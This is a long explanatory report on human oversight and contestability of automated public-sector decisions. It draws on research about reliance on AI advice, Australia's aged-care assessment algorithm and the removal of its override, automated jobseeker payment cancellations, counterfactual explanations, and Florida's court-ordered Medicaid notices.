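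This result is promising for an agency that wants the highest average accuracy, but much weaker as a safeguard for someone in Marta's position. The average improved because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people working independently tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who already had their own correct answer kept it 80 per cent of the time.

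The procedure also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The researchers simulated it from answers people had already given, so nobody has yet seen how tiebreakers behave when they know their role. Independent judgements can also rest on the same evidence. If the official and the software both refuse Marta's claim because of the same 1,900, no tiebreaker will see it.

### When an explanation helps the reviewer

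Research gives limited support to agencies' common hope that explanations will help officials spot bad outputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues likewise found no clear overall rise in d′ across the 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its answer.

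Explanations sometimes lead people to make worse decisions. TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Selten and colleagues cite another experiment, by van der Waa and others, in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. An explanation can make a wrong answer look well reasoned, so people may stop looking for problems.

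*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In the first experiment, 27 people got 37.0 per cent of visual puzzles right on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 per cent, but made them more confident. In a second experiment with similar puzzles, people who saw an explanation written by a language model corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, while people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each answer corrected 37.5 per cent. With 20 people in each group, the differences between the forms of support were not quite statistically significant.

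In the third experiment, which used written logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations helped. People who saw the language model's reasoning corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for people who saw only its answer. Those who saw the reasoning also followed more of its correct answers (89.2 versus 62.5 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less sceptical. But they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected, and these groups also had only 20 people each.

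The likely difference is how easily people can check the explanation. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of the question, but it is harder to check a verbal account of a visual pattern without solving the puzzle. The 2022 work on over-reliance supports this interpretation. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, its five experiments with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Giving people more text to read is not enough. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gave people AI-written analysis to help them predict incomes and reoffending, either all at once or piece by piece in random order. It concluded that neither format may have been effective in making people reflect critically on the AI's recommendation.

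An explanation that lets an official check Marta's refusal could be very short: "Wage register: 1,900, reported by employer. Application form: 1,300." The official can see that the figures conflict and use a pay slip to resolve the conflict. A fluent paragraph about the income limit and the purpose of housing benefit would be longer and more impressive, but the official could agree with all of it without learning that the 1,900 was wrong.

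## What happens when officials have no power to overrule the system?

In Australia, an assessor can spend up to three hours with a frail person and conclude that the software has assigned too little home care, but has no legal power to change the result. The assessor may have the time, training and first-hand evidence that substantive review requires, but not the authority.

The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes it as a rules-based algorithm. Its results determine how much government-funded help an older person can get through Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning.

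### From answers to a level of care

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain how the tool works. An assessor interviews the older person, using any of 11 clinically validated tests that seem relevant, and enters the answers. The algorithm first assesses what the person can and cannot do, then how well existing help meets their needs. Next, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complex than those of others with similar abilities and help. Finally, it classifies the person as ineligible for ongoing home support, eligible for a basic programme, or eligible for a particular level of Support at Home. An assessment delegate, the official with legal authority over the decision, approves the classification.

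Suppose an applicant named Arthur can't shower alone, but his daughter comes every morning to help. His difficulty counts in the first layer, and her help counts in the second. During the visit, she tells the assessor that her back is failing and she can't keep helping him much longer. If no question covers that, the assessor can write it in a free-text field, but the algorithm does not use free text.

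The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the formulas for the compounding factors. Arthur therefore could not repeat his whole calculation from the Rules, as Marta could repeat hers by adding 1,300 and 600.

### What changed on 1 November 2025

Support at Home and a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. A revised manual, which the department scheduled for release the day before, required assessors to accept the algorithm's result whenever they recommended ongoing home support. If the algorithm put Arthur at level 3, assessors could not move him to level 4. They could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care or help recovering after a hospital stay.

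The department's reason was that the Rules, which prescribe the criteria for each level, left no room for a different classification. The override function stayed in the software, with a prompt for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and contact assessment organisations whose staff used it outside the permitted cases. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

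Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played older people. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget. They could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. Without that figure, and some check on whether the challenges were justified, nobody can tell how many errors went uncorrected because the override was removed.

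At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that they provide a "check and balance" by making sure assessors have filled in the tool as trained. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. She added that the free text was useful for writing a support plan. The plan helps the person choose services, but it can only divide up the funding the algorithm allows.

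### The government's case for a fixed result

Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs often got very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20 to 25 per cent of approved home care packages were at the highest level, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to 4 billion Australian dollars in accumulated unspent funds.

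The regional gap is a serious argument against unlimited discretion. Some places may have frailer populations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave funding unused when they can't find a provider. Neither figure shows that the algorithm puts people at the right level. It could, for example, underestimate the needs of people with dementia consistently across the country.

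When money is limited, a fixed classification also makes spending easier to control and stops an applicant with a generous assessor from getting more than an equally frail neighbour. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, the independent official who oversees the aged-care system, accepts in the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that the tool is meant to make assessments consistent. But the Inspector-General argues that it also rations care, and that there is little public evidence for how the government set the service levels.

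The department often cites the tool's 22,000 trial assessments, which it collected in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data for the department and mainly considered whether they were suitable for building a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It thought any such system should prudently run this way for a period before being used to set funding. Taylor Fry did not examine the modelling, and its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

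The pilot tested the questions and supplied data for building the algorithm, but it did not test what would happen when the algorithm set people's funding and assessors could not intervene. This helps explain why the government can cite 22,000 trials while critics say that nobody trialled the algorithm. The department also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the algorithm, but this larger set of past assessments does not show what would happen under those conditions either.

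### The case for letting assessors disagree

Assessors' strongest argument is that they learn things the algorithm does not use. The Allegheny call workers corrected some wrong scores because they had heard the call and could open the records, and an assessor who has watched Arthur try to stand up has a similar advantage. But some assessors have less information, because about 24 per cent of assessments took place by telephone.

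Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors in opposite directions may instead cancel out, but even a small error matters if it moves someone across the boundary between two levels. More seriously, the article points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so neither the department nor its critics can say how accurate the algorithm is.

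The quality of the answers entered into the tool matters more when nobody can override the result. Pugh told the hearing that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". Two experienced former assessors described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic expectations about the number of assessments to Egan (2026), in *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*. Two people who left their jobs may not be typical, but the backlog makes the pressure they described plausible. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

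The gap in the system was clearest for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress within months. A separate algorithm sets each person's priority for Support at Home. According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the government announced a priority pathway for these patients in June 2026 after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The pathway solves the problem for one diagnosis, but only after somebody noticed the pattern and persuaded the government to act. An assessor who could override the tool could have raised the priority of the first such patient.

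### Requests for review

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. David Batt, an opposition politician, writes in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that the 989 requests came in the first five months. Even if they were spread over the seven months to the end of May, the monthly rate would be about ten times that of 2024–25.

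The increase shows that many more people objected, but not how many had received a wrong result. Publicity probably encouraged some requests, and the new programme changed what people could get and what they had to pay. Some requests may also have been about decisions other than the level of care.

The outcomes are more informative. At the April hearing, officials said that 24 of 181 completed reviews, or 13 per cent, had produced a different decision. By early June, the department had finalised 606 requests, and Liao gives the outcome of 541:

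| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed the decision in 22 per cent of all finalised cases, but in 59 per cent of the cases where they either confirmed or changed it. The second figure better measures what happened once a reviewer ruled on a case. It can't be applied to everyone the tool has assessed, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good reason to complain.

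If the Rules prevent a delegate from choosing another level, they presumably restrict an internal reviewer too. Many of the changed decisions may therefore have come from correcting an answer and running the algorithm again, rather than from a reviewer overruling it. A review would help Arthur if the assessor had ticked the wrong box about showering, but perhaps not if every answer was right and the level was still too low.

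### The Ombudsman's findings

SBS reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026 after receiving complaints, and published the findings on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

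The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automation to raise unlawful welfare debts. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be correct, because fixed rules are much easier to inspect than many machine-learning models, but only for people who can see them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman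 said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. It also noted that the trials and consultations the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The findings are strong evidence of poor administration, but they do not show that the algorithm underestimates people's needs overall.

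The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Because nobody has measured the algorithm's errors, nobody knows whether this would make decisions more accurate on average. Most of the American bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. Assessors may do better because they meet the person and have specialist training, but they could bring back the regional differences the government wanted to remove. The department could find out by allowing overrides, recording the reasons, and having independent clinicians assess a random sample of cases without seeing either result.

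### A narrower way to disagree

The department replied only that it noted the Ombudsman's proposal, and referred to a more limited way of escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

It is unclear how much power this will give anyone. Liao wrote in mid-2026 that assessors could change what went into the system, but that the algorithm would still determine funding. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the plan because it expected the System Governor, the head of the department, to have the final say. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and more detail on how people could appeal. If the System Governor can choose another level, the new route will let an official overrule the algorithm's result, which correcting answers cannot do.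 But someone who knows Arthur only from a file will then make the judgement, rather than the person who visited him.

The "exceptional" standard could be hard to meet. If the algorithm puts thousands of people one level too low, none of their cases is exceptional, even though each person may lose several hours of help a week.

Opposition senator Anne Ruston's bill goes further. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe their result was wrong. According to *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a public petition, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

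Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report linked flawed scoring to delays that forced people into hospital or residential care too early. It also cautions that an override would not repair the scoring. An assessor can correct Arthur's level, but the next applicant with the same answers will get the same wrong result. The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and expects to table its report in Parliament in the first half of 2027. That review could examine the scoring if it compares results with people's needs.

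### Cancelled payments that nobody considered

In Australia's system for jobseekers, the law gave officials discretion that the software did not let them use. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions can lose their payments. Between 2022 and 2024, the system automatically cancelled 964 people's payments.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the framework in two reports in 2025. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that cancellation was no longer automatic. The decision-maker had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances before choosing whether to cancel a payment. But the software continued to cancel payments without anyone considering those circumstances.

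Suppose a jobseeker missed several appointments because she was caring for her dying mother. The record of missed appointments is accurate and the software applied its rule correctly, so an official checking the inputs would find nothing to fix. But the law also required a decision on whether she should lose her payment in those circumstances, and nobody made one.

Some of the 964 people whose payments were cancelled might have lost them after proper consideration too. The failure was that none of them got that consideration, and reviewing the cases afterwards could not make up for the weeks in which someone had no money for rent.

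The two systems need different fixes. The jobseeker system needed to stop before cancelling a payment and send the case to an official who could decide. The aged-care system already sends each case to an official, but the law has to give that official the power to choose a different result. Arthur had already met an official, so a rule that only required "a human in the loop" would not have been enough for him.

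### What checking the inputs can catch

Checking inputs can be valuable. An official who could correct the 1,900 figure in Marta's file would not need the power to make an exception to the income limit.

Australian assessors have some power of this kind. If they find an error, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the original decision. But the daughter's failing back is a relevant fact that the algorithm may have no way of using, not an error in Arthur's answers. The algorithm may also have no way of using the fact that the jobseeker's mother is dying.

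Officials who can change only the inputs may also be tempted to enter whatever produces the result they think is right. Polish job counsellors sometimes made sure that homeless people ended up in a particular profile, whatever their answers. An Australian assessor might record that Arthur gets less help from his daughter than he does. There is no evidence here of how often this happens, and it would be hard to detect. It would help Arthur, but it would put a false statement in his file, and the department would then use that file to judge whether its algorithm was working.

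## What must an explanation contain for a person to contest a decision?

Marta can ask the agency to correct the 1,900 figure only if she knows the agency used it. An explanation can be true and clear without telling her this, because people want explanations for different reasons. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three purposes: helping a person understand a decision, giving her grounds to contest it, and showing her what to change to get a better result in future.

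### Understanding, recourse and contestability

An explanation can help a person understand a decision without settling whether it was right. Explanations for recourse are based on the assumption that the decision was right, while explanations for contesting it are based on the possibility that the agency made a mistake.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use loans to explain the difference between seeking recourse and contesting a decision. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she was a bad risk and wants to become a good one, while an applicant contesting the refusal believes that she would have repaid all along. Advice on saving more wouldn't help the second applicant, who needs evidence about the decision.

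### The nearest case that would have succeeded

A counterfactual explanation can serve either purpose, but it has a precise form. Let x be the facts that a system holds about a person, f the system that turns them into a result, and y′ the result she wanted. The counterfactual x′ is the set of facts closest to x that produces that result:

x′ = the input that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

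The function d measures the distance between the two sets of facts. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, then adding up the results. For a machine-learning model, they have a computer search for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises results far from the desired result, y′, and the second penalises large changes to the facts. The computer raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′.

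For Marta, x contains an income of 1,900, and the nearest income that qualifies is 1,500. But which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the limit rose to 2,000 for a household with one more member, and income typically varies by 300 and household size by 1. Lowering her income by 400 would then have a distance of about 1.3, while adding a household member would have a distance of 1. The nearest counterfactual would be that Marta would have qualified if she had another child. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not be the most useful.

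However many of these explanations Marta gets, they all rely on the agency's file without checking whether it is accurate. "You would qualify with an income of 1,500 or less" is correct, but it leaves out the 1,900 recorded in her file. Marta did receive 1,900 in March, so she may remember the extra 600 and assume the agency was right to count it.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual that mentions income at least narrows down what to check. This helps, but Marta would still have to ask for the wage entry, and the counterfactual about another child would not lead her to it.

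### Factors, rules and scores

The table compares four ways an agency could explain Marta's refusal and the fraud score that the same wage entry produced.

| Explanation | Refusal | Fraud score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "You would have qualified with an income of 1,500 or less." | "Your score would have been lower if your declared and recorded incomes had matched." |
| Main factors | "The main factors were your income and household size." | "The main factor was a difference between your declared and recorded incomes." |
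| Full rule | "The limit is 1,500 of regular monthly income. One-off payments do not count." | The model's formula, with every weight |
| Recorded facts | "Your employer reported 1,900 for March. We counted all of it as regular income." | "You declared 1,300. The wage register shows 1,900." |

The list of factors does little to help Marta contest the refusal, since she could have guessed that income mattered. It helps her more with the score, because it includes the mismatch, which leads her to the wage register.

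Marta needs both the full rule and the recorded facts to see that the agency made a mistake. From the rule she learns that a one-off payment should not count, and from the facts she learns that the agency counted hers. People who have the rule can also object to more than their own result. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) distinguishes between contesting an output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. If the law excluded one-off payments but the agency's rule included them, a lawyer could challenge the rule on behalf of everyone it affected.

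The full formula is less useful for the fraud score, because no rule sets what the score should have been. An honest claimant with an accurate file could use the formula to reproduce the 0.3, but she would learn only that the computer had calculated the score correctly. She needs to know what the agency did because of the score and what evidence would clear her.

### Why a strange explanation may prove little

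Some researchers hope that explanations will expose decisions that make no sense. For example, a model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit records rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is clearly flawed.

It may not have gone wrong about this applicant, though. Freiesleben and colleagues show why with an invented example. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but its faulty model accepts everyone between 25 and 75 per cent and rejects everyone else. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance finds that someone almost identical, with a chance just above 25 per cent, would have got the loan. The model does treat the two inconsistently, but its mistake is to accept the other person, whose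 chance of repaying is also below 50 per cent.

The same limit provably applies to other common explanations. For example, if a list of factors shows that higher income counted against someone, she can conclude at most that some of the model's estimates for similar people are wrong.

The argument also applies to fixed rules. If the agency told Marta that she would have qualified with an income of 1,400, she would know that the software was using the wrong limit. But an income of 1,900 would be over the correct limit too, so finding the error would help other claimants but not her.

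### What counts as grounds for revoking a decision?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. This standard is lower than the one for overturning a decision, and a pay slip showing 1,300 would easily meet it.

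Huang and Grote assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. That is true of Marta's refusal but not of many other public decisions, and they acknowledge that a human decision-maker complicates matters. An official might misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. If an official suspended Marta's payments after seeing her score of 0.3, proving the score wrong would not settle whether the suspension was also wrong, so she would need the official's reasons too.

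Huang and Grote then ask whether counterfactuals would reveal three kinds of error. They are best at revealing discrimination. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to reject candidates. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results, but he also had to show that his condition had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual about a protected characteristic can be enough by itself. For example, families caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could have made good use of a letter saying that their risk score would have been lower if they had been Dutch citizens.

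An agency is unlikely to send that letter unprompted. Software that generates counterfactuals for recourse looks for things people can change, so it tends to leave out nationality, sex and age. Discrimination may also appear only in combination. For example, a woman who isn't white might get the same result if only her race or only her sex were different, but a different result if she were a white man. Three such characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

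In the second kind of error, a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that rates a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue, because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet could help him object, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

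Counterfactuals are least useful for errors like Marta's. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt. A counterfactual will expose the mistake only if it happens to concern that figure. They think it is easier and better to show people their records and ask whether the details are correct. They say this guarantees that the bank will identify any error, which is too optimistic, since people overlook mistakes and may not report those in their favour. Showing Marta her record would still help her far more than a counterfactual.

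When checking the record cannot settle a case, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. Marta could ask what would have happened if her income had been 1,300. A caseworker who knows that employers often misreport one-off payments could suggest a question about them to someone who hadn't thought of it. The proposal has not been tested, and the caseworkers would be expensive.

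### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence strong enough that a decision-maker should change the decision by its own standards. They propose three kinds.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. When an agency trains a fraud model, it makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the agency trains 100 such models, and 70 flag a claimant while 30 do not. Whichever answer the data really support, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. The chance that this way of building models produces the wrong answer in her case is therefore at least

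θ = min(share that flag her, share that do not) = 0.3

This could help the honest claimant who has nothing to correct in her file. A θ of 0.3 is a good reason for an official to look at her case before suspending a payment, but a weak reason to declare her innocent. It would not help Marta, because the calculation assumes that the record is right. All 100 models might flag her for the same false mismatch, giving a falsely reassuring θ of zero. There are also no rival models to compare in her case, because her refusal came from an income limit set by law.

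Wrong input values are a much better fit. If Marta can prove that her regular income was 1,300, and the agency's own rule would pay her at that income, the agency has no principled reason to keep refusing. She doesn't have to criticise the rule. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people should be able to see the data used about them and try out different values.

The remaining kind is evidence that the system never considered, such as the early drafts of a student accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information. Officials are not ideal predictors, as the bail studies showed, so the proof does not guarantee that hearing more evidence will improve their decisions. But it does mean that an agency should have to justify refusing to consider such evidence.

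In benefit cases, the law may also limit what counts as evidence. The jobseeker caring for her dying mother had the kind of information that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, and the law required someone to consider it. But the aged-care rules gave Arthur's assessor no way to take his daughter's failing back into account. Whether the agency broke its own standards depends on whether those standards were to meet people's needs or to apply the prescribed formula.

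The two papers also differ in what they assume about the parties' interests. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the correct answer, and leave conflicts of interest for later work. Huang and Grote expect conflict, and warn that an organisation may choose explanations that protect it. Benefits agencies are somewhere in between, because they have a duty to pay people correctly, but finding a mistake may cost them money and lead to thousands of similar claims.

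### Florida's Medicaid letters

A recent court case shows which of this evidence matters in ordinary benefit decisions. Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, run by the states with federal support. After pandemic protections ended in 2023, Florida cut off many people whose incomes it found too high. The lawsuit concerned letters that did not state the income Florida used or the limit it applied.

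In *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the letters violated the constitutional right to due process. The judge wrote that they "border on the incomprehensible" and found that even people who knew the system well sometimes struggled to explain them. WLRN (2026), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that the state had to send new notices to roughly 500,000 people. An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a page by the National Health Law Program, one of the organisations representing the claimants.

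The court ordered Florida to state clearly in each letter whose coverage was ending and what household size and countable income it had used. The letter also had to name the category under which the person had qualified and explain any change of category. Florida objected that people should already know their category. The judge replied that a woman may know which category she belongs in without knowing which one the state has assigned her.

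The judge gave the example of a woman who had recently given birth. If Florida moved her out of the category for new mothers too early, she would face a stricter income limit and lose her coverage "based on income". A counterfactual explanation would correctly show that she would have kept her coverage with a lower income. But the mistake would be in an input value, her category, and she could find it only if the letter included that category.

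Florida also argued that countable income has no "real-life significance", because the state subtracts a deduction before comparing it with the limit. The court proposed adding the deduction to the limit instead. With a deduction of 100, comparing 1,900 with 1,600 gives the same result as comparing 1,800 with 1,500, and it uses the countable income stated in the letter.

A harder obstacle was that Florida's computer system apparently did not save the limit it had applied to each person or the other categories it had tried. The court therefore let the state link to a table of limits. An agency can't later explain a step it never recorded, so it has to decide what to store before it makes decisions.

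The order would have helped Marta a good deal, because it would have shown her the 1,900. But its required contents do not include the source of each part of the income, so someone with three jobs would see a total without knowing which employer to call. She could argue that she needs the breakdown, because the order also requires enough detail for people to judge whether the decision was accurate.

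### Objections to telling people more

Agencies worry that people will use explanations to cheat. In Poland, some unemployed people tailored their answers after the profiling questionnaire appeared online. Huang and Grote add that people who are already better off may find it easier to exploit such knowledge. This is a good reason not to publish a fraud model's weights and to be careful about letting claimants query the model repeatedly, since a dishonest claimant could keep changing a figure until the flag disappeared. To prevent this, an agency could rerun the model only with values that the claimant can document. The worry hardly applies to Marta's letter, because the income limit is public and telling her what her employer reported does not help her falsify that report.

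Suppliers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, though Marta's wages are not the supplier's secret. Wachter and colleagues see it as an advantage of counterfactuals that they reveal little about how a model works. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that giving people their full data and access to the model could expose confidential information, but reply that a right to contest is empty without evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. That reply is especially strong for a public agency, because it chooses its supplier and can negotiate the contract.

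Too much information can also make the useful part hard to find. Florida's letters had many sections, but the problem the court had to fix was the missing key figures, not the length. An agency that holds thousands of items could use counterfactuals to find the few that would have changed the result if they had been different, then print their actual values and sources. It should still provide the full file on request, in case it has picked the wrong items or the ones that suit it.

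Cost is the objection that depends most on what is disclosed. Printing figures that a system already holds should be fairly cheap. *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that the state fixed its letters within months under a court order, after saying it couldn't. Training 100 fraud models or hiring caseworkers would cost much more, and would make sense mainly where a prediction can seriously harm someone.

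### What the notice should say

A notice that let Marta challenge her refusal could be quite short:

- **The decision:** "We have refused your claim for housing benefit from 1 April."
- **The facts:** "We used an income of 1,900 for March. Your employer reported this amount to the wage register, and we counted all of it as regular monthly income. You declared 1,300."
- **The rule:** "The limit for a household of your size is 1,500 a month. One-off payments do not count." The legal provision would follow.
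- **Who decided:** "Software made this decision. No official has reviewed it."
- **How to challenge it:** "If any of this is wrong, or we have missed something, tell us by 12 May. A pay slip or a letter from your employer can correct the income. An official who can change both the figure and the decision will look at your evidence." The notice would also explain how to appeal and whether she could get any payment in the meantime.

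User studies can test whether people understand such a letter and act on it. Marta has to prove that 600 of the 1,900 was a one-off payment and that one-off payments don't count, and this determines what the letter must contain.

If the agency had suspended an existing benefit because of her fraud score, the notice would also need to identify the mismatch between 1,300 and 1,900, state what the official checked before suspending the payment, and list the documents she needs to provide to have it restored. It should also tell her that about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 have not misreported anything.

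## What have studies of explanation interfaces with citizens found?

Most studies of how citizens respond to explanations present an invented decision and ask people what they would want to know or how fair the decision seems. Their answers can show why a decision letter leaves people dissatisfied. But the invented decisions usually contain no mistake, so these studies can rarely show whether an explanation helps people find one.

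### What people want to know first

In 2019, Amsterdam proposed a model to help officials find homes that owners were illegally renting to tourists. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the model would use records about the residents, the building and earlier cases to calculate the probability of illegal renting. Officials would then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had not put the model into use by January 2024.

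In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, using the proposal as a scenario. Each person read a short news story about the system, then a warning letter, then an information sheet. The letter had the person's own name and address and the logo of the city where the home was. It said the city had found that the home was being rented illegally, and warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros if the owner did not follow the rules. The owner had six weeks to object by telephone.

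The letter mentioned no evidence. It also said that an owner who called could "provide an explanation for this violation", which presupposed that a violation had occurred.

The information sheet was based on Amsterdam's public register of algorithms. It described the system's purpose, its data, the type of model and the steps from a report to an investigation. It also listed the facts that had raised this owner's risk score, with a number for each. The largest numbers were for the street code (+3.87), whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) and the description of the property (+0.95). The researchers had made up these numbers to imitate SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each fact contributed to a model's result.

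All the participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out, but the list gave no explanation they could use. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said, complaining that a probability could be based on a thousand things. Participants distinguished between facts that raise a score and reasons that justify a penalty. A street code may help a model predict illegal renting, but living on a particular street breaks no rule, and an owner can't rebut it with a document.

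The list also named the facts without giving their values on file. An owner who reads "Floor surface area +0.63" does not learn what floor area the city has recorded, so she can't tell if it is wrong.

Participants wanted to respond differently depending on their situation. They said that if they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning once the city showed them its evidence. An owner with a licence could point to it. An owner who had never rented out the home would be worst off, because it is hard to prove that no tourists stayed there. Some participants wanted to challenge the system itself as well as its result, but only in that last situation.

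Participants' knowledge of AI also affected what they wanted to know. The researchers chose equal numbers of people with low, medium and high knowledge. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the model worked, since they weren't sure what they would do with the information. People with more knowledge wanted to check the data for bias and privacy problems. Only those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights or how the developers had built the model.

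Almost all participants wanted a short, clear explanation of their own case. One suggested a diagram of the case, with further detail at the end for anyone who wanted it. That is a sensible way to combine the short notice Marta needs with the technical information that a few people can use.

The participants all had university degrees and were used to dealing with digital platforms, so many benefit claimants would probably find the same material harder. A few admitted they would not have looked at the information sheet outside the interview, and some thought of objections only after reading it. The researchers recorded what participants said they wanted and how they said they would respond. They did not test whether participants understood the material or measure how many would actually have appealed, and participants had no real decision to check for errors.

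### Who should hear the objection?

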